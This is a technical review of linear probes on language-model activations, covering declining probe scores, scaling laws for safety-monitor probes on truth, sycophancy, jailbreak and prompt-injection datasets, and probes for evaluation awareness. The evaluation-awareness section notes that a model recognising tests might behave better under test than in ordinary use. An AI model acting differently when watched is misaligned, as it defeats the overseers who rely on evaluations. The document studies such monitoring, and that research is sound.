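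| Weight w | tanh(wx) | ReLU: max(0, wx) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

At w = 0.01 every output rounds to 0. At w = 0.3 the tanh unit gives eight different rounded outputs, and at w = 3 it gives only −1 and 1. The estimate therefore rises and then falls, but the true information stays at 3 bits because the exact output identifies x at every weight. The ReLU unit never separates the four negative inputs, but increasing the weight doesn't make the positive inputs harder to tell apart.

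Saxe and colleagues also found no evident causal link between compression and generalisation, since networks that did not compress could still generalise. Compression did not require random batches either, as it also appeared when they computed each update from the full training set. Later work has mostly supported them. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), a 2021 review by Geiger concluded that compression is more likely to be absent than present, and Lorenzen and colleagues found it consistently only in the output layer.

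One result by Saxe and colleagues does support a narrower version of the idea. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed that part, even though their total information about the input could keep increasing. This happened while the network was still fitting the labels, not in a separate later phase. Probe accuracy for an irrelevant property could therefore fall at any point in training, even while the model is still improving.

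### Competition from an easier feature

Image classifiers provide the clearest cases of training making a feature harder to decode. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks on artificial images. In one dataset, each image showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. They trained each network to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture), then used linear probes to test how well each could be decoded.

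The untrained AlexNet scored above 60% on both features at its last convolutional layer, where chance was 4.3%. Training raised the score for the feature the network had to name and lowered the score for the other, which stayed above chance. A second dataset, which combined shapes, textures and colours, gave the same result.

This result is consistent with compression, since the second feature was useless for the task. But Hermann and Lampinen also made images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks mostly represented only one of them, colour rather than shape and shape rather than texture. Colour was also the most decodable feature before training, followed by shape and then texture. The other feature in the pair was sometimes less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it would have been enough to solve the task, so discarding useless information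 does not fully explain the drop.

A network can come to rely more on the easier of two features even when that feature is less reliable. In another experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones that contained an easy feature, readable with a linear function, and a difficult one, which required an exclusive-or. The network came to rely more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label correctly only 80% of the time and the difficult one did so 90% of the time. The difficult feature was decodable only when the network relied on it. Individual numbers from the input remained about 80% decodable even when the feature they belonged to was useless for the task and was not itself decodable.

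These experiments compare a network before and after training, so they don't show what happens in between. The difficult feature's decodability probably never rose. Predicting the next word also uses far more features than naming a letter does, so language models are under less pressure to suppress them. A language model could still lose a feature this way if it first relied on one clue and later learned an easier one that served the same purpose. Evidence of this would be a second property whose score rises as the first one's falls.

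A network can also represent one feature much more strongly than another without losing either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd) at the same time. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the activations. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard feature.

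The network still represented the hard feature and used it. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers for that feature without changing its answers for the others. But when Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions along which the activations varied most, the network's accuracy was at chance on the hard feature and perfect on the easy one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions.

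Many probes favour strong features. If two classes lie ten times closer together, a linear probe needs weights ten times as large to separate them equally well. A plain probe with plenty of data can learn such weights, but a penalty on large weights pushes a probe towards smaller ones. The penalized probe's score on a weaker feature can then fall as another feature grows, even though the model still uses both perfectly.

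### A move to other layers

If a study probes only one layer, the probe's score falls when the property moves to another layer. As BERT's layers specialised late in training, topic information moved to lower layers and sentiment information to higher ones, so a probe on a middle layer could record a decline in either even if the network represented both at least as well as before. This may explain the dip in ALBERT's semantic role scores, because the probe read only the eighth layer.

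This explanation is easy to rule out when a study covers every layer. The PolyPythias probes mix all layers, so movement between layers can't account for the decline in the smallest models.

### A change from a linear to a nonlinear code

A linear probe can also fail because the same layer still encodes the property, but in a different form. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and the vectors form four equally large clusters centred on (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). At an early checkpoint, the label is positive in the two clusters where the first number is positive. The line where the first number is zero separates the classes, so the probe is 100% accurate.

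At a later checkpoint the four clusters are in the same places, but the label is now the exclusive-or of the two axes, so it is positive when the two numbers have different signs. The positive clusters are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No line separates them. A linear probe would need weights a and b and a constant c such that

$$a - b + c > 0,\quad -a + b + c > 0,\quad a + b + c < 0,\quad -a - b + c < 0.$$

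Adding the first two gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, a contradiction. A line can at best cut off one corner, for example by labelling everything with a sum above 1 as negative. That gets three of the four clusters right, or 75%.

In practice the score would probably be even lower. Probes usually minimise log loss, not the number of errors, and on these four clusters log loss is lowest when all the weights are zero and every example gets a probability of one half, which is no better than guessing. Every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 here because the four clusters are symmetric around the centre.

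The activations still determine the label, because each cluster contains examples of only one label. A probe that also receives the product of the two numbers is 100% accurate again, because the product is −1 for every positive example and 1 for every negative one.

A network can usually build such a code in several ways, which also makes it harder to detect. Lampinen and colleagues note that a network can compute the exclusive-or of X and Y as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and that the two methods produce different intermediate patterns in the activations. They therefore counted every possible pattern of the inputs to the hard feature, which captures any such code. Even then, the easy feature dominated when the network learned both features at once. The gap disappeared only when the network had learned the hard feature first.

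The difficult feature that failed in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment doesn't fit this explanation either, because nonlinear probes recovered it barely better than linear ones. None of the declines described here is known to come from a change in how the network encodes the feature, although few of the studies looked for one.

### Small models that run out of room

The late decline in the smallest Pythia models appears in their answers as well as in their probe scores. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. In the 14M model, small late changes in the activations went along with worse probe scores.

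They link the drop in accuracy to what Godey and colleagues (2024) call saturation, which is different from a probe curve levelling off. They describe the model's vectors as too narrow for its output weights. In the 14M model, the last activation vector has 128 numbers, so the scores of about 50,000 tokens can vary in only 128 independent ways. In the 410M model, which did not show the drop, the vector has 1,024 numbers.

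If this is the cause, the decline should depend on the model's width and affect many properties at once. This cause would also explain why behavioural performance fell in more of the models than probe scores did. The bottleneck is at the output, so a model may still represent grammar well in its middle layers, where a probe that mixes all layers can decode it. However, these models differ in more than width, and the PolyPythias runs don't vary width separately.

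### A fall that comes from the probe

The simplest way to get a decline is by chance. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of 360 checkpoints, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 89%, and the final score will on average be 9 points lower. A study that uses the same test sentences throughout will have correlated errors and a smaller gap. But a curve with many noisy points will usually reach its maximum before the end, so a fall from the maximum is not evidence of a decline unless it lasts for many checkpoints.

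The scale of the activations can cause a more systematic error. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* measured how much random noise it had to add to the activations of the 1B OLMo 2 before its probes dropped below 60% accuracy. This tolerance kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, and its average across layers declined. But the typical activation was about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same amount of noise disturbed the late layers much less. Scaling the noise to the size of the activations mostly flattened the decline.

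Ordinary probes have a similar weakness if the researcher uses the same weight penalty, learning rate and number of training passes at every checkpoint. Settings that suit the activations at step 10,000 may not suit those at step 100,000. A decline caused by unsuitable settings should disappear if the researcher rescales the activations at each checkpoint or tunes the probe separately for each.

### Abilities that fade in behaviour

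A model can also lose an ability while keeping most of the mechanism behind it. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) found that this ability can emerge and then disappear within a single training run.

Each of their training sequences contained eight images of handwritten characters with labels and a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from them. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels. To test for copying, the researchers relabelled the characters in each sequence as 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless.

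Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Wider models lost the ability more slowly, but deeper ones did not. The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which prevented the decline within the time tested. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying and memorising compete for room in the model's vectors. They did not test large language models, and they note that uneven word frequencies in natural text may delay the effect.

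Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller, two-layer model. While the model copies, the first layer passes information about each image to the label that follows it, and the second layer searches for a label whose image matches the one being classified. Later, the first layer stops doing this, and the second layer searches for the label that the model has memorised for the character in that image. The model still needs the right label to be somewhere in the sequence, so the new strategy combines memory and context.

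They showed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. At any checkpoint after the second layer had formed, replacing that layer with its version from the end of training left the model's behavior almost exactly the same. The model therefore lost the ability almost entirely because of changes in the first layer. The two strategies also help each other at first, since copying depends on parts of the second layer that the mixed strategy develops.

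Probe accuracy on this model could decline or not, depending on what the probe tested, though nobody has run the probes described here. After the switch, the vector for a label should no longer contain much information about the image before it, so the accuracy of a probe for that image would probably rise and then fall. Accuracy for the character in the final image should not fall, because the model still needs to recognise that character.

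### Telling the causes apart

No single test separates all of these explanations, but running four checks at the same checkpoints narrows them down considerably. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation once a linear probe's performance on one layer has started to decline.

| Cause | Probes on all layers | Nonlinear probe | Codelength | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
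| Compression | decline everywhere | declines | grows | steady, if the model doesn't need the property |
| Easier rival feature | decline, while the rival's score rises | declines, or partly recovers if the feature is only weak | grows, perhaps before accuracy falls | steady, unless it separates the two features |
| Move to another layer | another layer improves | declines on the old layer | shrinks on the new layer | steady |
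| Nonlinear code | may decline everywhere | recovers | grows for a linear probe, stays short for a nonlinear one | steady |
| Lack of room | decline for many properties at once | declines | grows | declines, mostly in narrow models |
| Probe artefact | irregular | changes with the settings | may change with the activations' scale | steady |

Nonlinear probes can do well even on an untrained network, so a high score at the late checkpoint is not enough to show that the network has changed how it encodes the property. The nonlinear probe should also recover the property with about as many training examples as the linear probe needed at its peak, and do much better than it does at step 0.

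When a property is getting weaker, codelength can rise before accuracy falls, because the probe has to specify its weights more precisely. But the usual prior favours small weights, so a change in the activations' scale alone can also lengthen the code. Rescaling the activations to the same average size at every checkpoint removes this problem.

The behavioural test has to use the property being probed. A multiple-choice benchmark depends on too many abilities at once, and the mid-sized Pythia models got worse at one while their probe scores held up. A steady behavioural score also doesn't rule out a real loss, because the model may have switched to another strategy that gives the same answers. Singh and colleagues' models kept improving on their training sequences as they lost the ability to copy, and the switch was visible only on sequences with altered labels.

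For the 14M Pythia model, the data cover three of the four checks: the probes read all layers, the change appears in both F1 and codelength, and the model's answers get worse. This suggests that the model lacks capacity, although a nonlinear probe could still show that some of the information survives in another form. ALBERT's dip in semantic roles is small and comes from one layer of one run, so either movement between layers or chance could explain it.

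## How do probe results change with model size?

Larger models usually give higher probe scores. Final F1 rose with size across the PolyPythias, and on the prompts that listed entities with their tasks, probes did much better than chance only on Pythia models of 1B parameters or more. Neither result shows how well a probe would work on a model ten times larger. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Yuchen Wu of the University of Washington and Jerry Wei of Anthropic propose formulas to predict this. They study probes as safety monitors, which check a model's activations for signs of harm during use. Each new model needs a new probe, so a formula that predicts the probe's error would save a lot of labelling.

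### Minimal pairs

To measure the effect of model size, researchers need a task on which even the largest model's probe has room to improve. Most publicly available safety datasets are too easy for this. Wu and Wei trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B for 14 of them, and on half, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14, so vocabulary alone partly predicted the labels.

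They therefore built six datasets, each with at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples. The examples come in minimal pairs, two texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label.

| Dataset | What the probe has to detect | How the two texts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | a false statement of fact | one man "served in" the US Army or the US Marine Corps |
| Sycophancy | an assistant agreeing with a false claim | the user's claim is true or false, and the reply is the same |
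| Policy violation | content that breaks a stated rule | same content, different rule |
| General harm | a harmful request | asking how to print "twenty pound notes" or "stage money notes" |
| Jailbreak | a harmful request inside text meant to make a model comply | same surrounding text, different request |
| Prompt injection | a harmful request inside an email, web page or other data | same surrounding data, different request |

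Each false statement in the truth dataset uses the answer from a true statement about someone else, so a probe can't tell from the answer alone whether a statement is true. The probe is also tested on different relations from those it was trained on, such as marriages after training on birthplaces, so it has to learn something general about true statements. The words still contain a few cues to whether a statement is true. For example, one test relation is a person's given name, which often appears in the full name, and a classifier that uses only the words gets an AUROC of 0.85 on it.

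The main results cover 20 base models from five families: Qwen2.5 (seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B), Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. For each model and dataset, Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe on the last token's vector at one layer. The CC++ probe, taken from a system for blocking jailbreaks, uses all layers at every token, gives each token a linear score and keeps the highest smoothed score in the text. On a 7B model, the CC++ probe has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

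### The size law

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on truth (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72B model. In between, the errors lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means that they follow a power law:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The predicted error is A·N<sup>−α</sup>, where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at 1B parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls. For Qwen2.5 on truth, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of the model multiplies the predicted error by 2<sup>−0.22</sup>, or 0.86, so halving it takes a model roughly 25 times as large. Every model's error is within 0.012 of the predicted value.

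The same seven scores bend towards 1 and seem to level off when plotted as AUROC, but the error does not level off. Wu and Wei fitted formulas that included a constant for error that no model size could remove. The constant was 0 on five tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth, though this holds only for the sizes they tested.

### The label law

The size law gives the error with plenty of labels, which acts as a floor for each model. With fewer labels the error lies somewhere between the floor and 0.5, the error of guessing. Wu and Wei describe this with one more constant, B, which is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on truth. D is the number of labels:

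$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fraction is the share of the distance from 0.5 to the floor that remains. It is 1 with no labels and falls to one half at D = B/√N. A larger model reaches one half with fewer labels, about 400 at 72B and 1,230 at 7B.

Take 1,000 labels as an example. The model called 7B really has 7.6 billion parameters, and its predicted floor is 0.15 × 7.6<sup>−0.22</sup>, or about 0.10. The 72B model (72.7 billion) has a floor of about 0.06. The predicted errors are

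$$E(7.6,\,1000) = 0.096 + 0.404\cdot\frac{3400}{3400+2760} \approx 0.32$$

$$E(72.7,\,1000) = 0.058 + 0.442\cdot\frac{3400}{3400+8530} \approx 0.18$$

The gap of 0.13 between the two models is more than three times the gap between their floors. If the larger model kept its lower floor but needed as many labels as the smaller one, its error would be 0.30. The lower floor accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the gap, and the rest comes from the larger model's probe needing fewer labels. The exact split depends on which effect is added first.

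The mixture changes with the label budget, as these predictions from the formula show:

| Labels | Error at 7B | Error at 72B | Factor per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

With 100 labels, a researcher would conclude that model size hardly matters. With 1,000 labels, the factor is close to that of the floors, but for a different reason. Most probing studies use hundreds or a few thousand labels, so their curves over model size reflect both how well a property can be decoded and how quickly a probe can learn to decode it.

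The formula is only approximate. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it was 2,132 labels instead of 1,230 for the 7B model and 243 instead of 400 for the 72B model. These values give errors at 1,000 labels of 0.37 and 0.14. The 72B model's measured curve supports the separate fit, since it reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels. The formula's single constant B is convenient but understates the difference between these two models.

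### Differences between families and tasks

The size law fits all five families, with different constants in each. The table gives the results for the CC++ probe on truth, with the last two columns calculated for a model of exactly 8B parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Factor per doubling | Floor at 8B | Labels to cover half the distance at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.06 | 140 |
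| Gemma-4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.09 | 510 |

A model's family can matter as much as its size. By these formulas, an 8B Qwen3.5 model has about the same floor as the 72B Qwen2.5 model. A plot that mixes families could therefore show almost any trend, depending on which families the small and large models come from.

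Some of the slopes are also poorly determined. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to every sequence of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. Pairs gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, where the negative value means the larger model did worse. Sequences of four sizes, which span at least a ninefold range, gave 0.17 to 0.25. The OLMo-3 slope comes from only two models and could easily change if the family had more sizes.

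Parameter counts are ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The last-token probe's error on it was 0.044, between the 0.028 that the family's line predicts for 35B and the 0.089 it predicts for 3B. The error on a Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model also fell between its two predictions, and both models' errors were closer to the prediction for the total parameter count.

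On Qwen2.5, general harm and sycophancy improved fastest, with error multiplied by 0.75 at each doubling of model size. Policy violation improved slowest, with a factor of 0.89. The label law fits worst on general harm and prompt injection, where error falls much more gradually with added labels than the law predicts. Its predictions differ from the measured error by up to 0.12. Putting an exponent on the label term fixes most of this but adds another constant.

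The choice of probe also affects the slope. On the 0.5B model with a million labels, the CC++ probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's, but on the 32B and 72B models the difference was less than 0.005. Size therefore looks more important with the last-token probe, which has a factor of 0.82 per doubling on Qwen2.5, compared with 0.86 for CC++. Probing only the final layer would exaggerate the effect of size further. At every Qwen2.5 size, the last-token probe did best 64 to 80% of the way through the network. Moving from there to the final layer raised its error by 0.084 on the smallest model and by 0.018 on the largest.

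### Predicting a larger model

The laws are most useful if they hold for models that were not used to fit them. Wu and Wei fitted them to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the next size up. Of the 72 predictions with the most labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Predictions from a straight line through the two largest fitted models, with error plotted against the logarithm of size, were within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

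A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error being predicted is 0.06, so relative error is a stricter test. The size law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases. A trivial rule, which predicts that the next model will have the same error as the largest one so far, did so in 49%. The law's median relative error was 19%, against 26% for the trivial rule, so its advantage when predicting one step up in size is modest.

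The law's advantage over the trivial rule grows with larger jumps in model size. Using Qwen2.5 models of up to 3B, the law predicted the error at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the trivial rule. Predictions are less reliable with fewer labels. Over whole label curves, only 47% of the one-step predictions were within 0.02.

A team could also use the laws to choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. One test compared these options by the product of parameters and labels. In 45 cases where one option's product was at least twice the other's, the laws correctly predicted which was smaller 33 times, compared with 26 for the best alternative rule. Weighting labels differently would change the set of cases and might change the score.

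### Structures described in a prompt

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) also found that probe results improve with model size, in this case for arrangements that no model could have memorised. The study gave models short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane" and tested whether a probe could reconstruct the whole arrangement. The descriptions covered spatial layouts, the order of mathematical variables, family trees, metro maps, and scenes in which people help or follow one another. Each text ends with a question that lists all the entities in a fixed order, and the probe reads the vectors of those names. Because the names in the question are the same however the entities are related, the probe can succeed only if the network has carried information about the relations forward to those vectors.

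The polar probe extends the structural probe, which looks for distances in a sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix P that maps activations to a smaller space. For two entities with vectors h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub>, it computes

$$\delta_{ij} = P\,(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of δ should rank pairs of entities by how many relations separate them. Its direction should match the one the probe learns for each type of relation, such as "left of". The researchers scored both with a rank correlation, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. They trained on 30 structures per domain, each described in 20 ways, and tested on 50 new ones. In the middle layers of an 8B Llama 3 model, the correlation was about 0.8 for distances and between 0.5 and 0.7 for relation types.

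Memorising a label for each word doesn't help here, since every test structure is new. On Pythia models from 14M to 6.9B parameters, the polar probe's scores rose with size in all five domains. On untrained copies of these models, the scores stayed near chance at every size, so width alone doesn't make these structures decodable.

Diego-Simón and colleagues projected activations to 128 dimensions for all model sizes, which limits but doesn't remove the advantage of larger models. The probe matrix P has one column for each number in the activation vector, so the probe had about 16,000 weights on the 14M model and over 500,000 on the 6.9B model. They probed only the middle layer of each model in this comparison.

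The same probe's scores on nine checkpoints of OLMo-7B rose gradually during training, and most were still rising at the end. Metro maps became decodable later than the other structures. They are also the hardest to fit into the probe's geometry, because the number of stops between two places on different lines doesn't behave like a distance on a flat surface.

### Properties that seem not to improve

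Probe results for some properties, such as grammar, improve little or not at all as models get larger. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on BLiMP's sentence pairs and tested on a separate synthetic set has an AUROC of 0.97 on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The error falls from 0.03 to 0.02, although the results look flat. Wu and Wei found that the error for truth is multiplied by 0.86 with each doubling of model size, and at that rate three doublings would reduce an error of 0.03 to 0.019. But the figures are rounded, so they are also compatible with no change. The task is too easy to show whether size matters.

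Policy violation is a better candidate because its error is high enough to leave room for improvement. On Gemma-4 its α was only 0.04, so the error falls by only about 7% from the smallest model to the largest, which is about six times the size. The labels may be the cause. They come from a mix of human votes, lists of categories and other language models, and if many are wrong, no probe can reach a low error on any model.

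Averages over many tasks can also hide properties that don't improve with model size. Holmes, a 2024 benchmark by Waldis and colleagues, probes models for many linguistic phenomena. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes a shorter version, FlashHolmes, with nearly 200 datasets in five areas: morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. With separate scores for each area, researchers can see which ones depend on size.

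*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) notes that Waldis and colleagues compared models of different architectures and sizes and found that probe scores for morphology correlate strongly with results on reasoning tasks. This doesn't show that morphology helps with reasoning, because the two could both improve with size without either affecting the other.

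### Evaluation awareness

The clearest disagreement about size concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law, from 0.27B to 70B parameters.

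They computed their probe directly from 203 pairs of prompts with contrasting answers, without iterative training. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for deployment from the average for testing and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then applied the probe to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of tests and some of ordinary use, such as a request for a lecture. Each model's score was the distance of its best layer's AUROC from 0.5.

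The evidence for a scaling law is weak. Apart from Qwen, the paper names ten models, and Gemma-3 is the only family among them with more than two sizes. The researchers plot the trend as a smoothed line and give no exponent. They left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size, and suggested that its training data had contained benchmark material.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the method with more sizes per family and included Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

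| Model | Probe AUROC | Best layer, as a share of depth | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |
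| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 52% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Most of the changes between Qwen sizes are therefore too small to interpret, and the safest reading is that there is no clear trend. The drop in Gemma 2 is much larger than the sampling error. The 27B model's AUROC of 0.586 is only slightly higher than the 0.56 or 0.57 that the best of 46 uninformative layers would reach by chance if the layers were independent.

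The probe works best on the 14B Qwen model at the first of its 48 layers. According to Manek's description of the method, the probe reads each layer's input, which at the first layer is just the word vectors. It takes its direction from the vectors at the answer position, so at that layer the direction can depend only on the answer letters, such as A and B. If this direction separates the prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, it must do so through the words in the prompts. For this model, that is a simpler explanation than Manek's suggestion that larger models may recognise a test earlier in the network because they represent it more abstractly.

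Manek tested whether models had memorised the benchmark and found no sign of it, but that test doesn't cover differences in vocabulary. A classifier trained only on the words of the 400 prompts would show how high a score vocabulary alone can produce. Without that baseline, neither study can show that a higher score means better recognition of tests.

Unlike the safety probes, this direction is derived from one synthetic dataset and tested on another, so its score depends on how well it transfers between the two as well as on how strongly the model encodes the concept. The falling scores in Gemma 2 could mean that larger models represent tests less clearly, or only that they separate the two datasets more.

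### Why larger models give better scores

Where scores improve with size, the most obvious explanation is that larger models have learned more facts. A probe can't reliably classify a claim that Bruce Darnell served in the Army if the model has never learned anything about him. This probably contributes to the results on truth, but it can't explain the results on every task. Whether a request is harmful depends much less on rare facts, yet scores on general harm improved faster with size than scores on truth.

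The sycophancy dataset provides a more direct check, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in that family, judged correctly. If knowledge were the main reason for the improvement, the error on this dataset should barely depend on model size. Instead, it fell much faster with size than the error on the truth dataset, with an α of 0.41 compared with 0.22. The filter is imperfect, though, and some of the accepted facts may be lucky guesses. It accepted 71,708 pairs, about one in eight of those in the truth dataset, while random guessing would have accepted one in four.

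Wider activations are a second possible explanation. A longer vector gives a linear probe more numbers to combine, so it might separate the classes better even if the network has learned nothing more. In the Qwen2.5 family, width grows from 896 to 8,192, almost in proportion to the square root of the parameter count, so the effects of width and size are hard to separate. The label law fits the five families almost as well with width in place of size. Across families, width predicts the error on truth somewhat better than the parameter count does, but the two are about equal over all six tasks.

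The polar probe's results on untrained networks show that width alone is not enough on that task. Wu and Wei report no results on untrained networks, but two of their comparisons hold the width constant. The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models both have vectors of 5,120 numbers, but the larger one has 64 layers instead of 48. On five of the six tasks, the CC++ probe needed fewer labels on the 32B model for every tested target error it could reach. On the sixth task, truth, it needed more labels on the 32B model to reach errors of 0.20 and 0.15, but fewer to reach 0.10. The CC++ probe reads every layer, so it also had a third more weights on the larger model.

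The second comparison uses checkpoints of the same model, and the scores improve a great deal with training even though width stays fixed. On the 7B OLMo-3, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main stage. It then fell to 0.105 during a second stage only 3% as long, so that stage's text or training settings probably mattered too. On the 32B model, the error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the main stage, and to 0.072 in the released version. Width may still help a trained network, and a fairer test would match the number of dimensions and labels across sizes.

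The label curves favour the third explanation, that larger models encode the same property more regularly. On truth, the CC++ probe needed 8,177 labels to cover half the distance to its floor on the 0.5B model and 243 on the 72B model, even though its number of weights grew from 21,504 to 655,360. A probe with more weights normally needs more labels, so the property must have become much easier to find among everything else the activations represent.

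On small models, the CC++ probe, which reads every layer and token, does much better than a probe that reads only the last token at a single layer. This suggests that the useful information is scattered. On the largest models, the two probes perform nearly the same with enough labels, so these models seem to have gathered the information into one vector by that layer.

Larger models don't seem to have converted the truth of a statement from a nonlinear code into a linear one. Neural-network probes with up to 256 hidden units did no better than linear probes on the same layer and token, with an average change in AUROC of −0.001 over 13 models of different sizes. If small models had stored truth in a moderately nonlinear form, the neural-network probes should have recovered some of it.

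Codelength would measure regularity more directly. Wu and Wei did not compute it, although their label curves contain much of the same information. In the PolyPythias models, codelength improved with size mainly on semantic tasks, but all of those models are smaller than the smallest model in the safety-probe study.

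## What makes two points on a probe curve hard to compare?

A probe's score depends on what the network has learned, but also on the test sentences, the number of labels, the layer and the size of the activations. Two points on a curve are comparable only if these other factors stay the same or the researcher has measured their effect. An onset also depends on the threshold and the unit of training time.

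Several of these problems appear in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a single-author preprint from June 2026 that doesn't seem to have gone through peer review. Its main data come from the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B mentioned above, which end at step 36,000 and cover about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the model's training.

### Words that give away the label

The study used four sets of sentence pairs and measured the lexical floor for each set with a classifier whose only input was which words a sentence contains.

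| Property | How the two sentences differ | Lexical floor | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral judgement in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

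Properties with higher floors had earlier onsets. With four properties, the two orders would match by chance once in 24 times, so this is weak statistical evidence. Still, the onsets can't show that the model learned moral vocabulary before syntax, because a label that depends on one telling word is easier to decode anyway. The syntax probe was also at a disadvantage because all four probes read the average of a sentence's token vectors, which blurs word order, and many of the syntax pairs differ in word order.

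Splitting a sentence pair between the training and test sets makes the floor too low. If the sentence with "protect" is in the training set and its counterpart with "humiliate" is in the test set, the classifier tends to get the test sentence wrong, because the two share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. The study therefore kept both halves of a pair on the same side of the split. It also took the larger of the classifier's accuracy and 1 minus its accuracy, since a classifier that is reliably wrong has also found a pattern. This rule raises the floor slightly, so pure guessing on 100 sentences would score about 0.54.

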